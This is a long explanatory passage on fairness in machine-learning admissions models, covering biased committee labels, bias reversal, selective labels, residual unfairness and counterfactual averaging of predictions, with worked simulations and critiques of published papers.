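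The most fragile assumption is that the committee rejects deserving women at random. If it instead rejects those who list a women's society, and their files include that detail, a model can learn to reject the same women. The model then agrees with the committee more often and can still have equal true positive rates when measured against the committee's labels. The constraint permits this model, just as it permits the perfect copy in the 80/60 example.

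Even the simulated committee doesn't discriminate as uniformly as the theorem requires. If we take its treatment of men as the fair standard, a woman with a score of 0 has a 27% chance of admission instead of 50%, a loss of nearly half. A woman with a score of 100 has a 73% chance instead of 88%, a loss of about a sixth.

The theorem also assumes that equal shares of men and women deserve a place. If only 40% of the women in the example had strong records, a rule that admitted everyone with a strong record would accept 90% of deserving men but 86% of deserving women. The most accurate rule would then fail the standard even with perfect labels, and the university would have to choose a different rule to meet it.

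Equalized odds, a slightly different constraint, can fail where equal opportunity works. It would rule out the best rule in the example, because that rule admits 10% of the men and 37% of the women whom the committee rejected. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) confirmed this in simulations that mislabelled up to 45% of a minority group. A learner constrained by equalized odds could not recover the best rule, because that rule violated the constraint on the biased labels.

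In another simulation, about bank loans, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* found that when repayment was recorded inaccurately, only two of the remedies it tried helped: leaving out the sensitive attribute, and adjusting the decisions so that both groups had equal acceptance rates. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on Blum and Stangl's guarantee, which covers only some kinds of label error.

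Blum and Stangl describe a simpler remedy, which is to give more weight to the women the committee admitted. In the example, counting each admitted woman three times makes women's odds of admission in the data equal to men's. The 90 admitted women with strong records then outweigh the 110 rejected ones, so the unconstrained learner also finds the best rule. Reweighting can fail if the files are also missing many of the women the committee rejected, because the admission rates may then look equal even though the labels are still wrong.

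Both remedies depend on an assumption that the university can't check from its files. The committee in the example admitted half of the men and a quarter of the women. If equal shares deserved a place, it must have turned away half of the deserving women. But a fair committee would have produced the same files if only a quarter of the women had deserved a place, including 45% of those with strong records. In that case, with either remedy, the university would admit 200 women with strong records, 110 of whom did not deserve a place.

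## Would it help to predict success at university instead?

A university could train its model to predict students' results after they arrive, such as their first-year grades or whether they graduate. The target would then no longer include the committee's preference for men. Cowgill's hiring experiment is encouraging because its algorithm, which learned from job offers instead of the screeners' choices, selected more women than the screeners did.

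The committee still affects the data, because only the students it admitted have results at the university. Depending on how the committee chose them, the new model may favour women or continue to favour men. The results themselves can also be unfair.

### Choosing an outcome

Success could mean good first-year grades, graduation from this university, or a degree from any university. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give each applicant two potential outcomes, one if the university admits them and one if it rejects them. The second can also be a success, since a rejected applicant may graduate from another university.

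Suppose one applicant has a 90% chance of getting a degree if admitted and an 85% chance if rejected. For another applicant, the chances are 75% and 40%. A model that predicts success ranks the first applicant higher, but admission would make a much bigger difference to the second. To choose by that difference, the university would need to estimate both chances for each applicant, but it can observe at most one of the two outcomes.

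Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, warn that data scientists often choose an outcome because it is convenient. They give the example of an American algorithm meant to direct the sickest patients to extra care. It predicted patients' medical costs instead of their health, which created large racial disparities in who got the care. First-year grades, the outcome in a well-known study of law students, are convenient because they are available quickly. But they depend on which courses students take, and graduation depends partly on whether students can afford to stay.

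The university can observe any outcome it chooses only for students who enrolled. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the admissions data that Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims used, a model of success could have learned from at most 12% of the applicants in the test set, and from fewer if some admitted applicants went elsewhere.

### When women faced a higher bar

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply with a test score of 70, and that success means a first-year average of B or better. The committee reads the applicants' recommendation letters, but the files don't record the letters' contents. In each group, 30 applicants have strong letters and a 90% chance of success if admitted, 40 have average letters and a 70% chance, and 30 have weak letters and a 50% chance. If everyone were admitted, 70% of the men and 70% of the women would succeed.

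The committee admits men with at least a 60% chance of success but requires at least an 80% chance for women. It therefore admits the 70 men with strong or average letters, of whom 55 succeed, and the 30 women with strong letters, of whom 27 succeed. The admitted women succeed more often than the admitted men with the same recorded score because the committee was more selective with women.

A model that knows only sex and test score would learn the following probabilities for these applicants.

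| What the model predicts | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Admission by the committee | 70% | 30% |
| Success, using admitted students only | 79% | 90% |
| Success, with rejected applicants counted as failures | 55% | 27% |
| Actual chance of success if admitted | 70% | 70% |

Changing the target from admission to success turns a large advantage for men into an advantage for women. In log-odds, the effect of being a man goes from about +1.7 to −0.9. But the university gets this result only if it leaves rejected applicants out of the training data. If it includes them and records "no" under "achieved a B average here" for everyone who never enrolled, the model learns the committee's bias again.

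### Why the bias can reverse

Rambachan and Roth call this change of direction bias reversal and prove that it holds under fairly general conditions. Let μ be the average chance of success among all applicants with the same record. Let u be how far an applicant's own chance lies above or below that average, given everything the committee knows. The committee admits a woman if

μ + u ≥ c + τ

where c is the bar for men and τ is the extra amount it demands from women. In the example, μ is 70%, c is 60% and τ is 20 percentage points. A model trained on admitted students predicts

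μ + (average of u among those admitted)

The average of u is 8.6 points for the admitted men and 20 points for the admitted women, so the model predicts 79% for the men and 90% for the women. Raising τ excludes the women with the lowest u, so the average among the remaining women cannot fall. As the committee's bias against women increases, the model's predictions for them therefore become more favourable, while its predictions for men stay the same.

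The model's predictions for women are more favourable but less accurate. It would overestimate both groups' chances of success by about 9 points if the bar were equal, but with the higher bar it overestimates women's chances by 20. If the university relied on the model and admitted all 100 women with a score of 70, only 70 of them would succeed.

The theorem assumes that the committee judges women's prospects as accurately as men's but demands more of women. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. If the committee instead ignored women's letters and admitted 30 women at random, 70% of the admitted women would succeed, compared with 79% of the admitted men, and the model would favour men. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or judgements that are noisier for one group, could lead to different conclusions.

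Reversal also requires the committee to know something relevant that the files leave out. If the files recorded the letters, the model would correctly predict a 90% chance of success for both men and women with strong letters. But the data would include no results for women with average letters, because the committee admitted none, so the model's predictions for them would depend on the assumption that they do as well as similar men.

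The model's inputs must also include applicants' sex or other columns that predict it. If the inputs predict sex only partly, the committee's bias can either widen or narrow the gap between the groups.

Reversal can also hurt a group that the committee favoured. Suppose the committee admitted all 100 women but only the 70 men with strong or average letters. The model would predict success for 70% of women and 79% of men, so it would penalise women even though the university had tried to help them.

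Rambachan and Roth checked the theorem with New York's stop-and-frisk data. Officers who are biased against African Americans search more African Americans who are unlikely to be carrying anything illegal, so searches of African Americans find illegal items less often. In the artificial datasets, as the simulated bias increased, a model trained on what the searches found placed fewer African Americans in the higher-risk half, while a model trained to predict the searches themselves placed more there. The simulated officers followed the kind of rule that the theorem assumes, so the results are not evidence that real officers or real committees discriminate in this way.

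An employer that cares only about performance might still prefer the model that inherits the bias. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares a model that inherits the bias with one that reverses it, for a firm whose past hiring data come from a prejudiced manager. The firm does better with the model that reverses the bias if the manager's prejudice is below a certain level, and with the model that inherits it if the prejudice is above that level.

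### A fairness adjustment that hurts women

A university might train a model to predict students' success and then adjust the cut-offs so that men and women who would succeed have the same chance of admission (statistical equal opportunity). Kallus and Zhou (2018) prove in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that if a prejudiced policy determined whose outcomes are in the data, the group it disadvantaged can remain at a disadvantage after this adjustment.

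For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply at each of three test scores, 50, 70 and 90. An applicant's percentage chance of success equals their score, whatever their sex. The committee admitted all the men but only the women with scores of 70 or 90. A new model predicts everyone's chances correctly, and the university plans to admit applicants with a score of at least 70.

| | Men | Women |
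|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would succeed if admitted | 210 | 210 |
| Successes in the university's records | 210 | 160 |
| Share of recorded successes above a cut-off of 70 | 76% | 100% |
| Share of all potential successes above a cut-off of 70 | 76% | 76% |
| Share of recorded successes admitted after the adjustment | 76% | 76% |
| Share of all potential successes admitted after the adjustment | 76% | 58% |

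The single cut-off treats men and women equally, but it appears to favour women in the records because they leave out the 50 women who would have succeeded with a score of 50. To equalise the recorded rates, the university would have to reject more than half of the women with a score of 70. Women who would succeed would then have a 58% chance of admission, compared with 76% for men who would succeed.

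Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt", meaning that the old policy accepted weaker-looking candidates from one group than from the other. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, they equalised the two groups' true positive rates among people whose loans the lender had approved. At any true positive rate between 58% and 95%, the adjusted policy was still unfair to the disadvantaged group in the full population.

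They also used the stop-and-frisk data to train a model that decides whom to search for weapons. They adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that, in the city's whole population, the model would target 11% of innocent non-Hispanic white people, 14% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people the police stopped resemble those they didn't.

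This result and bias reversal both arise because the committee selected women more strictly than men. When the committee relied on information missing from the files, the stricter selection raises the model's predictions for women. When the files contain everything the committee used, the predictions can be right for everyone, but the stricter selection makes a fair cut-off look too generous to women. A university that adjusts its cut-offs could therefore undo a reversal or introduce a new bias against women.

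Kallus and Zhou propose giving more weight to the kinds of people whom the old policy usually excluded. If the committee had admitted one in ten of the women with a score of 50, each of those admitted would count ten times. Their five successes would then count as 50, and the university would see that the cut-off of 70 was fair.

A university is well placed to do this because it keeps rejected applicants' files. But the weights are correct only if, among applicants with the same record, admission was unrelated to later success. This condition fails if the committee learned something useful from letters and interviews. Weighting also can't help if the committee admitted no women with a score of 50, as in the table, because none of them has a university result to weight.

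### When the grades are unfair

Both theorems assume that the university measures success the same way for everyone. Suppose that lecturers mark women down, so that one in five women whose work deserves a B average does not get one. In the example with the recommendation letters, the recorded success rate of admitted women then falls from 90% to 72%, below the men's 79%. The model favours men again, although women are as likely as men to deserve a B average and the committee held women to a higher standard. In this example, the model stops favouring women once unfair marking removes about 13% of their successes.

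Rambachan and colleagues divide the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups into three parts:

gap = difference in true outcomes + difference in measurement error + difference in estimation error

For men and women with a score of 70, the part of the formula for true outcomes is zero, because their true outcomes are equal. Unfair marking lowers women's average measured success by 14 points, from 70% to 56%. Selection makes the model overestimate the measured success of all applicants by 16 points for women and about 9 for men, which raises its prediction for women by about 7 points relative to men. Together, these effects make the model's prediction about 7 points lower for women than for men.

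The university would see only the 7-point gap. Correcting just one of the two errors would widen the gap between equally promising men and women. If the university corrected only the marking, the model would favour women by 11 points, and if it corrected only the selection problem, the model would favour men by 14.

Even grades that accurately record students' work can reflect unfair treatment. Suppose a department is so unwelcoming to women that they learn less there. Their lower grades are real outcomes, so an accurate model would predict lower grades for the next women who apply. A university that used those predictions for admissions would be rejecting women because of how it treats them. Rambachan and colleagues point out that better training data and better measures cannot remove a difference in true outcomes, and that removing it may require changes outside the algorithm.

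### When the same score means different things

A model that predicts success can correct for a test that understates some applicants' preparation, while a model of past decisions may copy the error. Suppose a test understates women's preparation by 10 points because they have had less coaching, and a student's percentage chance of success equals their true preparation. Among applicants who score 70, 80% of women and 70% of men would succeed. A model that includes sex can learn this from students' results. If equal numbers of men and women scored 70, a model without sex would predict 75% for both, which is too low for the women and too high for the men.

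Suppose instead that the test is accurate but unfair marking lowers women's recorded success rate by 10 percentage points. A model that includes sex would predict 60% for women and 70% for men, although their true chances are the same. Without sex, it would predict 65% for both. Including sex therefore hurts when the grades are biased, even though it helps when the bias is in the test.

Simulations first published in 2023, and reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, show a similar contrast. The researchers generated data from equations so that they could add bias separately to the applicants' attributes or to the outcome. When the attributes were biased, leaving out group membership could introduce unfairness. Adjusting the predictions after training worked against several kinds of bias, often with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was a mismeasured outcome, such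 as inaccurately recorded loan repayments.

A university cannot always tell from students' results which kind of bias is present. If women do better than men with the same test score, the test may understate women's preparation, or the committee may have admitted only the most promising women. In the first case there is good reason to predict more success for women in general, but in the second only for women who met the committee's higher standard. To tell the two cases apart, the university would need to know how the women it rejected would have done.

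The simulation paper also connects the choice of remedy to assumptions about the groups. Someone who believes that test scores measure ability accurately will treat a gap in scores as a real difference in ability, while someone who believes that the groups are equally able will treat the same gap as measurement error.

### Predicting college grades with and without race

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of including race in models that predict college grades. The data came from a national survey that followed Americans from eighth grade in 1988 until their mid-twenties, and the sample contained 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. The models used school grades, courses, activities and the survey's own achievement tests to predict whether a student's college grade average would be below 2.75 on a four-point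 scale. About 18% of the white students and 31% of the Black students had averages below 2.75.

They then simulated a college that admitted half of the sample. For each model, they ranked Black and white students separately by predicted grades and varied how many places went to each group. The table shows how many Black students the college could admit while keeping the share of admitted students with low grades at 14%.

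| Model used to rank students | Black students in the admitted class |
|---|---|
| Race left out | 7% |
| Race left out, with school records adjusted so that both groups have the same averages | 11% |
| Race included | 19% |

Including race helped because the model without it misranked many Black students. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a college that prefers fairness should change how it uses its predictions, for example by setting different cut-offs, but not how it makes them.

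The size of the gain may depend on the share of applicants admitted. If the admitted class was half of the 4,743 students, 19% of it would be about 450 people, or nearly every Black student in the sample. A selective college that admits one applicant in ten could get very different results. The conclusion also depends on college grades being a fair measure of success. Rambachan and colleagues, a group that includes all four people who wrote the earlier study, accept that such results rest on assumptions that may not hold when nobody can define the right outcome precisely.

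Selective labels are less of a problem here than they would be at a single university, because the sample includes students from many colleges with different admissions policies. But the sample leaves out everyone who never attended a four-year college, and a B at one college may represent better work than a B at another.

*Predicting College Freshman GPA* (Sanchez, 2025), a more recent study, reaches a different conclusion about race. It compared ordinary logistic regressions with a more complex model designed to be fair. The regressions tended to do better on measures of fairness, particularly when they used scores on the ACT, an American entrance test. Leaving out race introduced no notable bias and may have made the predictions fairer. The report was published by the company that sells the ACT, which has an interest in showing that its test predicts grades fairly. Whether including race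 helps depends on how differently the other columns predict success in each group, which can vary between datasets.

*Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, 2023) found larger problems with models of student success. They were less accurate for students from racial minorities, and common corrections generally failed to remove the disparities. According to Inside Higher Ed, when the models were wrong about Black and Hispanic students, they mostly underestimated their success, while they overestimated the success of white and Asian students. Even a calibrated model could show some of this pattern if graduation rates differ between the groups.

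Colleges often use such models to find students who need support, so underestimating a student may lead only to an unnecessary offer of help. In admissions, the same mistake could lead to a rejection. *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, the American Educational Research Association's summary of the study, warns that colleges could turn minority applicants away because earlier students of the same race had been less successful.

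## How can the model be made to treat equally qualified applicants alike?

Under the committee's rule, a woman with a test score of 85 has a 67% chance of admission and a man with the same score has an 85% chance. A university can give them the same probability without refitting its model. It runs the model on each applicant twice, once with sex recorded as female and once as male, and averages the two predictions. *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* proposes this averaged predictor. It satisfies counterfactual equal opportunity because changing an applicant's recorded sex no longer changes the result.

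### Averaging the two predictions

The university first fits the ordinary logistic regression with the column for sex included. For each new applicant, it keeps the qualifications a as they are and computes one prediction with the sex entered as "woman" and one with it entered as "man". It then weights each prediction by that sex's share of all applicants:

averaged prediction = P(woman) · f(woman, a) + P(man) · f(man, a)

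The weights are the same for everyone, so the program doesn't need to know the new applicant's own sex.

Half of the simulated applicants are men, so applicants A and B both get the average of a 67% chance as a woman and an 85% chance as a man, which is about 76%. Applicant C, the woman who scored 65, gets 68%, the average of 57% as a woman and 79% as a man. A stays ahead of C because A scored higher.

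Wang and colleagues print 0.77 for A and B, which matches the average of the log-odds rather than the average of their two probabilities. The log-odds, 0.7 and 1.7, average to 1.2, and the sigmoid of 1.2 is 0.77. They may have entered 0.5 for sex in the fitted formula, which differs slightly from averaging the probabilities but gives nearly the same result.

Across the simulated pool, averaging raises women's mean predicted chance of admission from 50% to 61% and lowers men's from 72% to 62%. The remaining gap of just under one point comes from the men's slightly higher scores. The expected number of admissions barely changes, from 3,061 to 3,063 out of 5,000.

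If the committee had been fair, the coefficient for sex would be close to zero and averaging would change almost nothing. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) proposes the same average under the name "marginal interventional mixture". The paper presents leaving a fair model nearly unchanged as an advantage over other corrections, which often bias models trained on unbiased data.

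### Why the training data must include sex

Deleting the column for sex also gives A and B the same probability, which is again 0.76 in the simulation. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same standard in an admissions example and meets it by considering only rules that ignore sex. Averaging and deletion both meet the standard, so the standard alone gives no reason to prefer averaging.

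Dropping the sex column and averaging over it give different predictions when other columns help predict sex. Both methods average the committee's admission rates for men and women. A model trained without the column weights each rate by P(s | a), the share of that sex among applicants with qualifications a, while the averaged predictor weights it by P(s), the share among all applicants.

In the example, the committee admitted 60% of men and 40% of women. It ignored whether applicants had attended a certain type of school, which 90% of the men and 10% of the women had.

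| Applicant | Model with sex | Model without sex | Averaged predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man from this type of school | 60% | 58% | 50% |
| Woman from this type of school | 40% | 58% | 50% |
| Man from elsewhere | 60% | 42% | 50% |
| Woman from elsewhere | 40% | 42% | 50% |

When the data include sex, the regression in effect compares men from the two kinds of school with each other, and does the same for women. The school made no difference within either group, so it gets no weight. If sex is left out, the school is the only column that can account for the committee's preference for men, so the regression gives it weight. Averaging over sex after the regression is fitted removes the effect of sex while that effect is still confined to its own column.

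The same thing happens with attributes that the committee did consider. In the earlier grades example, the committee added 2 percentage points for each extra grade point, but a model that left out sex added 3, because men had higher grades. The averaged predictor adds 2, as the committee did.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes an audit based on this difference. The auditor fits the model with and without the sensitive attribute and compares the effect of a suspect column in each version. If the column has a smaller effect when the attribute is included, it was a proxy for that attribute. Here the school's effect drops from 16 percentage points to zero, and the effect of a grade point drops from 3 to 2.

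Economists proposed this method well before the machine-learning papers. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) suggested including the prohibited characteristics when estimating the model, then setting them to their average when predicting. In a linear model, this is identical to averaging the predictions. On data from an American system that selects unemployed people for help in finding work, the method removed the proxy effects and predicted better than a model that left out contentious columns such as postcodes.

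Insurers have their own version, the "discrimination-free price", which averages a customer's expected claims over a chosen distribution of the protected attribute. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) credits it to Lindholm and colleagues. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that deleting the attribute gives the same price when the attribute doesn't help predict claims once the other columns are known. For a university, that would mean a committee with no direct preference for men. Averaging and deleting also give the same result if the qualifications carry no information about sex, which is nearly true in the simulation.

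Averaging predictions over race doesn't remove a committee's bias against a proxy for race. Suppose the committee marked down everyone with a foreign surname, including the few white applicants who had one. A regression that includes race would assign this penalty to the surname, and the averaged predictor would keep it because the averaging varies only race.

Strong proxies also make the correction less precise, because two effects that usually occur together are hard to separate. In the school example, the margin of error for the effect of sex is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be if the school were unrelated to sex.

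### Is this the closest fair model?

Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim in Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper, that the averaged predictor stays closer to the fitted model than any other predictor that meets their standard. The proof contains an error. Once it is corrected, deleting sex usually gives a predictor closer to the fitted model than averaging does.

A predictor that meets the standard must give one probability p to everyone with qualifications a. The fitted model gives them f(s, a), which depends on their sex. The usual measure of the distance between two such probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra penalty a model expects to pay for using p when the right probability is f. Averaged over the applicants with qualifications a, the distance is

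Σ_s w(s) · [ f·log(f/p) + (1 − f)·log((1 − f)/(1 − p)) ]

where f is short for f(s, a) and w(s) is the weight on each sex. The slope is zero at

p = Σ_s w(s) · f(s, a)

so the closest single probability is indeed a weighted average of the two predictions. Everything then depends on the weights. The proof uses P(s), the share of each sex among all applicants. But the distance is an average over applicants who have qualifications a, and among them the share of each sex is P(s | a). With those weights, the formula for p is exactly the one for a model trained without sex, provided the fitted model has learned the committee's rates.

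In the school example, the average penalty, measured against the committee's decisions, is 0.673 for the fitted model, 0.680 for the model without sex and 0.693 for the averaged predictor. The model without sex has a penalty closer to the fitted model's because it uses the type of school to recover part of the committee's preference for men.

The theorem does hold if sex and qualifications are independent. It also holds if the average is over an imagined population in which each applicant's sex is drawn at random, whatever their qualifications. Wang and colleagues may have had this population in mind, since an intervention on sex would produce it. But a university that tests its models on real files averages over the applicants in those files instead.

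The error does not affect the fairness of the averaged predictor, which depends only on a. It does remove closeness to the biased model as an argument for choosing that predictor, but this was not a very good argument, since the closer model here keeps 12.8 points of a 20-point bias.

Wang and colleagues called the corrected decisions "theoretically optimal" in the abstract of their 2019 paper. They dropped that phrase from the abstract of the 2023 journal version, but they still describe decisions that "capture the historical data as well as possible" while being provably fair. If "the historical data" means the actual files, the same objection applies.

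### Results on income data

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The equal-opportunity gap in the table is the average change in the prediction when only a person's group changes.

| Model | Accuracy | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 78.6% | 2.5 points |
| Averaged predictor | 77.4% | 0 |
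| Model without the sensitive attributes | 77.3% | 0 |

The averaged predictor is 0.1 percentage points more accurate than deletion, a difference of about 16 of the roughly 16,300 people in the test data. That is too few to show that one method predicts better. The two methods tied on data about reoffending.

Averaging lowers accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and deletion lowers it by 1.3. Either correction removes roughly half of the fitted model's improvement over a program that predicts a low income for everyone. That program would be right about 76% of the time, the share of people in the Adult data who earn $50,000 or less.

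### Accuracy when the labels are biased

An admissions model is accurate when it agrees with the committee's past decisions, so a correction that stops it from repeating the committee's discrimination should make it less accurate. This differs from predicting income, where accuracy means agreement with what people really earned.

In the simulation, we can work out how the same committee would have decided without its bias, and so see what the usual test does not show. Two obvious ways to remove the bias are to have the committee treat everyone as it treated men or treat everyone as it treated women. The table shows how often each model's decisions, with a cut-off of 0.5, would match those of each version of the committee.

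| Decisions used as the right answers | Fitted model | Averaged predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The actual, biased committee | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| The committee treating everyone as it treated men | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| The committee treating everyone as it treated women | 56.5% | 58.9% |

The correction appears to lower accuracy by 3 points when the model is tested on the university's own files, but it raises accuracy by 2 or 3 points when the model is compared with the decisions of either version of a fair committee.

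*Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu, 2019) proposes a general test for such corrections, which is to train a model on decisions that may be discriminatory and measure its error, called the cross-loss, on decisions that are not. In its example, a lender's fair interest rate is a base rate minus an amount based on the applicant's salary, but some clerks add an amount that depends on race. A model trained on those clerks' rates learns the racial surcharge. If the lender deletes race from the data, the model instead gives weight to a proxy such as postcode, and this weight grows with the correlation between postcode and race. If the lender trains the model with race included and then averages its predictions over race, the model recovers the fair formula.

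Averaging provably minimizes the cross-loss if the discrimination adds a fixed amount for each group and the model has the right form. However, it recovers the fair rule only up to a constant, because no method can determine from the files whether the committee gave men a bonus, penalized women, or did some of each.

The proof also doesn't cover a committee that discounts women's qualifications. Suppose each extra grade point raised a man's chance of admission by 2 percentage points and a woman's by only 1. The averaged predictor would raise everyone's chance by 1.5 points, so men and women with the same grades would get the same result, but half the discount would apply to everyone. Even the simulated committee departs slightly from the assumption, because its bonus for men is constant in log-odds rather than in probability.

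### Scoring everyone as if they were men

A university that considers the committee's treatment of men correct could enter "man" for every applicant instead of averaging. This meets the same standard of equal opportunity, and no applicant's predicted probability goes down. Applicant A's rises from 67% to 85%, and applicant B's does not change.

The drawback is a larger class. The table shows the simulation's results when each applicant's chance of admission equals the prediction, and when the cut-off is 0.75.

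| Prediction used | Mean for women | Mean for men | Expected admissions out of 5,000 | Women and men above a cut-off of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 50% | 72% | 3,061 | 0% and 47% |
| Averaged predictor | 61% | 62% | 3,063 | 17% and 19% |
| Everyone scored as a man | 72% | 72% | 3,603 | 45% and 47% |
| Everyone scored as a woman | 50% | 51% | 2,523 | 0% and 0% |

Scoring every applicant as if they were a man would admit about 540 more people than the committee did, nearly all of them women. Few universities have that many spare places. If the cut-off stayed at 0.75, this method would admit about 2,300 people and the averaged predictor about 900, so a university would have to choose a new cut-off after any correction.

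If the university fills a fixed number of places from the top of a ranking, it admits the same applicants whichever corrected prediction it uses. In a logistic regression with a single coefficient for sex, entering "man" adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, so the order of applicants is the same whether the university scores them all as men, scores them all as women or averages the two. With 3,061 places, it admits everyone with a score of about 40 or more, which is 60% of the women and 62% of the men. The uncorrected ranking would admit 35% of the women and 87% of the men. Some men now lose out from the correction, since every extra woman admitted takes a place that a man would have had.

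The choice does matter if the committee judged men and women by different criteria and the model includes terms that capture this. For example, a committee might credit men but not women for playing sport. Scoring everyone as a man would then give every athlete full credit, scoring everyone as a woman would give them none, and averaging the two scores would give them about half.

Grabowicz and colleagues object to measuring everyone against one reference group, because the choice of group is arbitrary and gets harder with more than two groups. A university correcting for ethnicity would have to name one ethnic group as the standard. Averaging over the groups avoids this, but it still requires a choice of weights. Grabowicz and colleagues use the weights that best fit the training data, and they average over every combination of the protected attributes. A university could average over sex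 and race together, which would account for a penalty that applied only to Black women, provided the model had a term for that penalty.

### The same idea in 2026

In *CAFP* (Counterfactual Averaging for Fair Predictions), Arévalo and Oliva (2026) present the average as a new method. It is the averaged predictor of 2019, except that it gives each of two groups a weight of one half, whatever their actual shares. A university could use it even with a model bought from a company that won't disclose how the model works, as long as the model accepts sex as an input. The university would run every applicant through the model twice, once as each sex, and average the results. This moves each prediction by exactly half the difference that sex had made.

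Arévalo and Oliva tested the method on three standard datasets, using logistic regressions and two kinds of model built from decision trees. The gap in the table is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The groups are men and women in the income dataset, racial groups in the reoffending dataset, and people on either side of age 25 in the credit dataset.

| Data | Model | Accuracy before and after | Gap before and after |
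|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | Logistic regression | 84.6%, 84.3% | 19, 12 points |
| | Random forest | 84.1%, 84.5% | 19, 18 points |
| | Boosted trees | 86.9%, 86.8% | 18, 16 points |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Logistic regression | 66.6%, 66.5% | 24, 16 points |
| | Random forest | 66.2%, 65.5% | 18, 13 points |
| | Boosted trees | 66.2%, 65.6% | 18, 14 points |
| Credit (German Credit) | Logistic regression | 74.2%, 73.8% | 11, 5 points |
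| | Random forest | 75.5%, 75.4% | 6, 4 points |
| | Boosted trees | 74.8%, 74.9% | 7, 4 points |

Averaging never lowered accuracy by more than 0.6 points. Another method, which adjusts decisions until both groups have equal error rates, lowered it by 1.6 to 4.6 points but usually narrowed the gap further. Some gap should remain after averaging because it does not remove differences in the other attributes.

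The figures for logistic regression on the income data need checking. Arévalo and Oliva report a gap of 18.7 points when the model receives the right sex for everyone, 17.8 when it receives the wrong sex, and 11.6 when each person's two predictions are averaged. An ordinary logistic regression can't produce these three numbers. Each person's averaged prediction lies between the other two, and changing the recorded sex from female to male shifts everyone's prediction in the same direction, so the averaged gap must also lie between the other two gaps. Either the model was more complicated than described or one of the figures is wrong.

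A more general weakness of averaging is that it can remove only what the model attributes to sex directly. On the income data, it reduced the random forest's gap by only one point. The forest probably relied little on the column for sex because marital status and other columns already contained much of the same information.

This problem would have been extreme in GRADE, the Texas admissions model. Its penalty on large coefficients had set the weights for gender, ethnicity and national origin to zero, so averaging over those attributes would not have changed any score, even if the model had learned a bias through the applicant's university. A university that plans to average should exempt the sensitive attributes from any such penalty when it fits the model.

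The theory in *CAFP* offers little protection here. Arévalo and Oliva prove that averaging gives two equally large groups the same mean prediction if the other attributes are unrelated to group membership, but in that case deleting the sensitive attribute would work just as well. They also state that the remaining gap between people in different groups who had the same outcome is at most half of the average change in the original model's predictions when the group is switched. They suggest that an organisation could compute this limit and use it to certify its model as fair.

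The limit is wrong for any model that uses a proxy in place of the sensitive attribute. The model based on type of school doesn't take the applicant's sex as an input, so switching the sex doesn't change its predictions and the limit is zero. A university that relied on the certificate would conclude that this model is perfectly fair. But among applicants whom the committee admitted, the model's average prediction is 56.4% for men and 43.6% for women.

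## What if group membership has affected the qualifications themselves?

The averaged predictor doesn't adjust test scores for the effects of group membership. If women score lower than equally able men because they had less coaching, they still have a lower average chance of admission. Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness for cases like this. It requires that an applicant's chance of admission would be the same if they had belonged to another group and their qualifications had changed as a result.

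*Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* adopts the same standard and calls it "affirmative action" because a university that meets it makes up for past disadvantage.

### Changing an applicant's sex and letting the score follow

Let A(s′) be the qualifications an applicant would have had in group s′. For an applicant with sex s and qualifications a, and for any other sex s′, counterfactual fairness requires

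P(D(s, A(s)) = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(D(s′, A(s′)) = 1 | S = s, A = a)

The left side is the applicant's actual chance of admission, since A(s) is the record they submitted. On the right side, both the sex and the record change. Counterfactual equal opportunity instead uses the same record, a, on both sides.

Finding A(s′) takes three steps: abduction, action and prediction. In the simulation, an applicant's score is a background factor, drawn at random between 0 and 100, plus 2 points for men. The background factor stands for everything except sex that influenced the score. Applicant C is a woman with a score of 65, so her background factor is 65 (abduction). We then change her sex to male and keep the background factor the same (action). The recomputed score is 65 + 2 = 67 (prediction).

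C did better than most women, and the same background factor would have put her ahead of most men. Without the first step, we could only say that C would have been a man with an average score, about 52.

Nobody knows the background factors of real applicants, so Wang and colleagues estimate them. They subtract the average score of an applicant's group from the applicant's own score, then add the difference to the other group's average. This is correct if group membership moves everyone's score by the same amount. Even the simulation has a small exception, because scores stop at 100. A man who scored 100 may have had a background factor anywhere from 98 to 100, so we can't say exactly what he would have scored as a woman.

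### The adjusted-score predictor

To meet the standard, Wang and colleagues apply the averaged predictor to the score the applicant would have had as a woman and to the score they would have had as a man. They then average the two results:

adjusted-score prediction = P(woman) · f(A(woman)) + P(man) · f(A(man))

Here f is the averaged predictor. It gives applicant C a 68.0% chance with her own score of 65 and a 68.8% chance with a score of 67. The mean is 68.4%. In the paper, where the coefficients come from a fitted model, her chance rises from 69% to 70%. (The last line of the printed algorithm uses the original score again, but this is a misprint, since the formula and the example use the recomputed one.)

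If C had been a man, the university would have received a score of 67, worked out that a woman would have scored 65, and averaged the same two predictions, so C's chance would have been the same.

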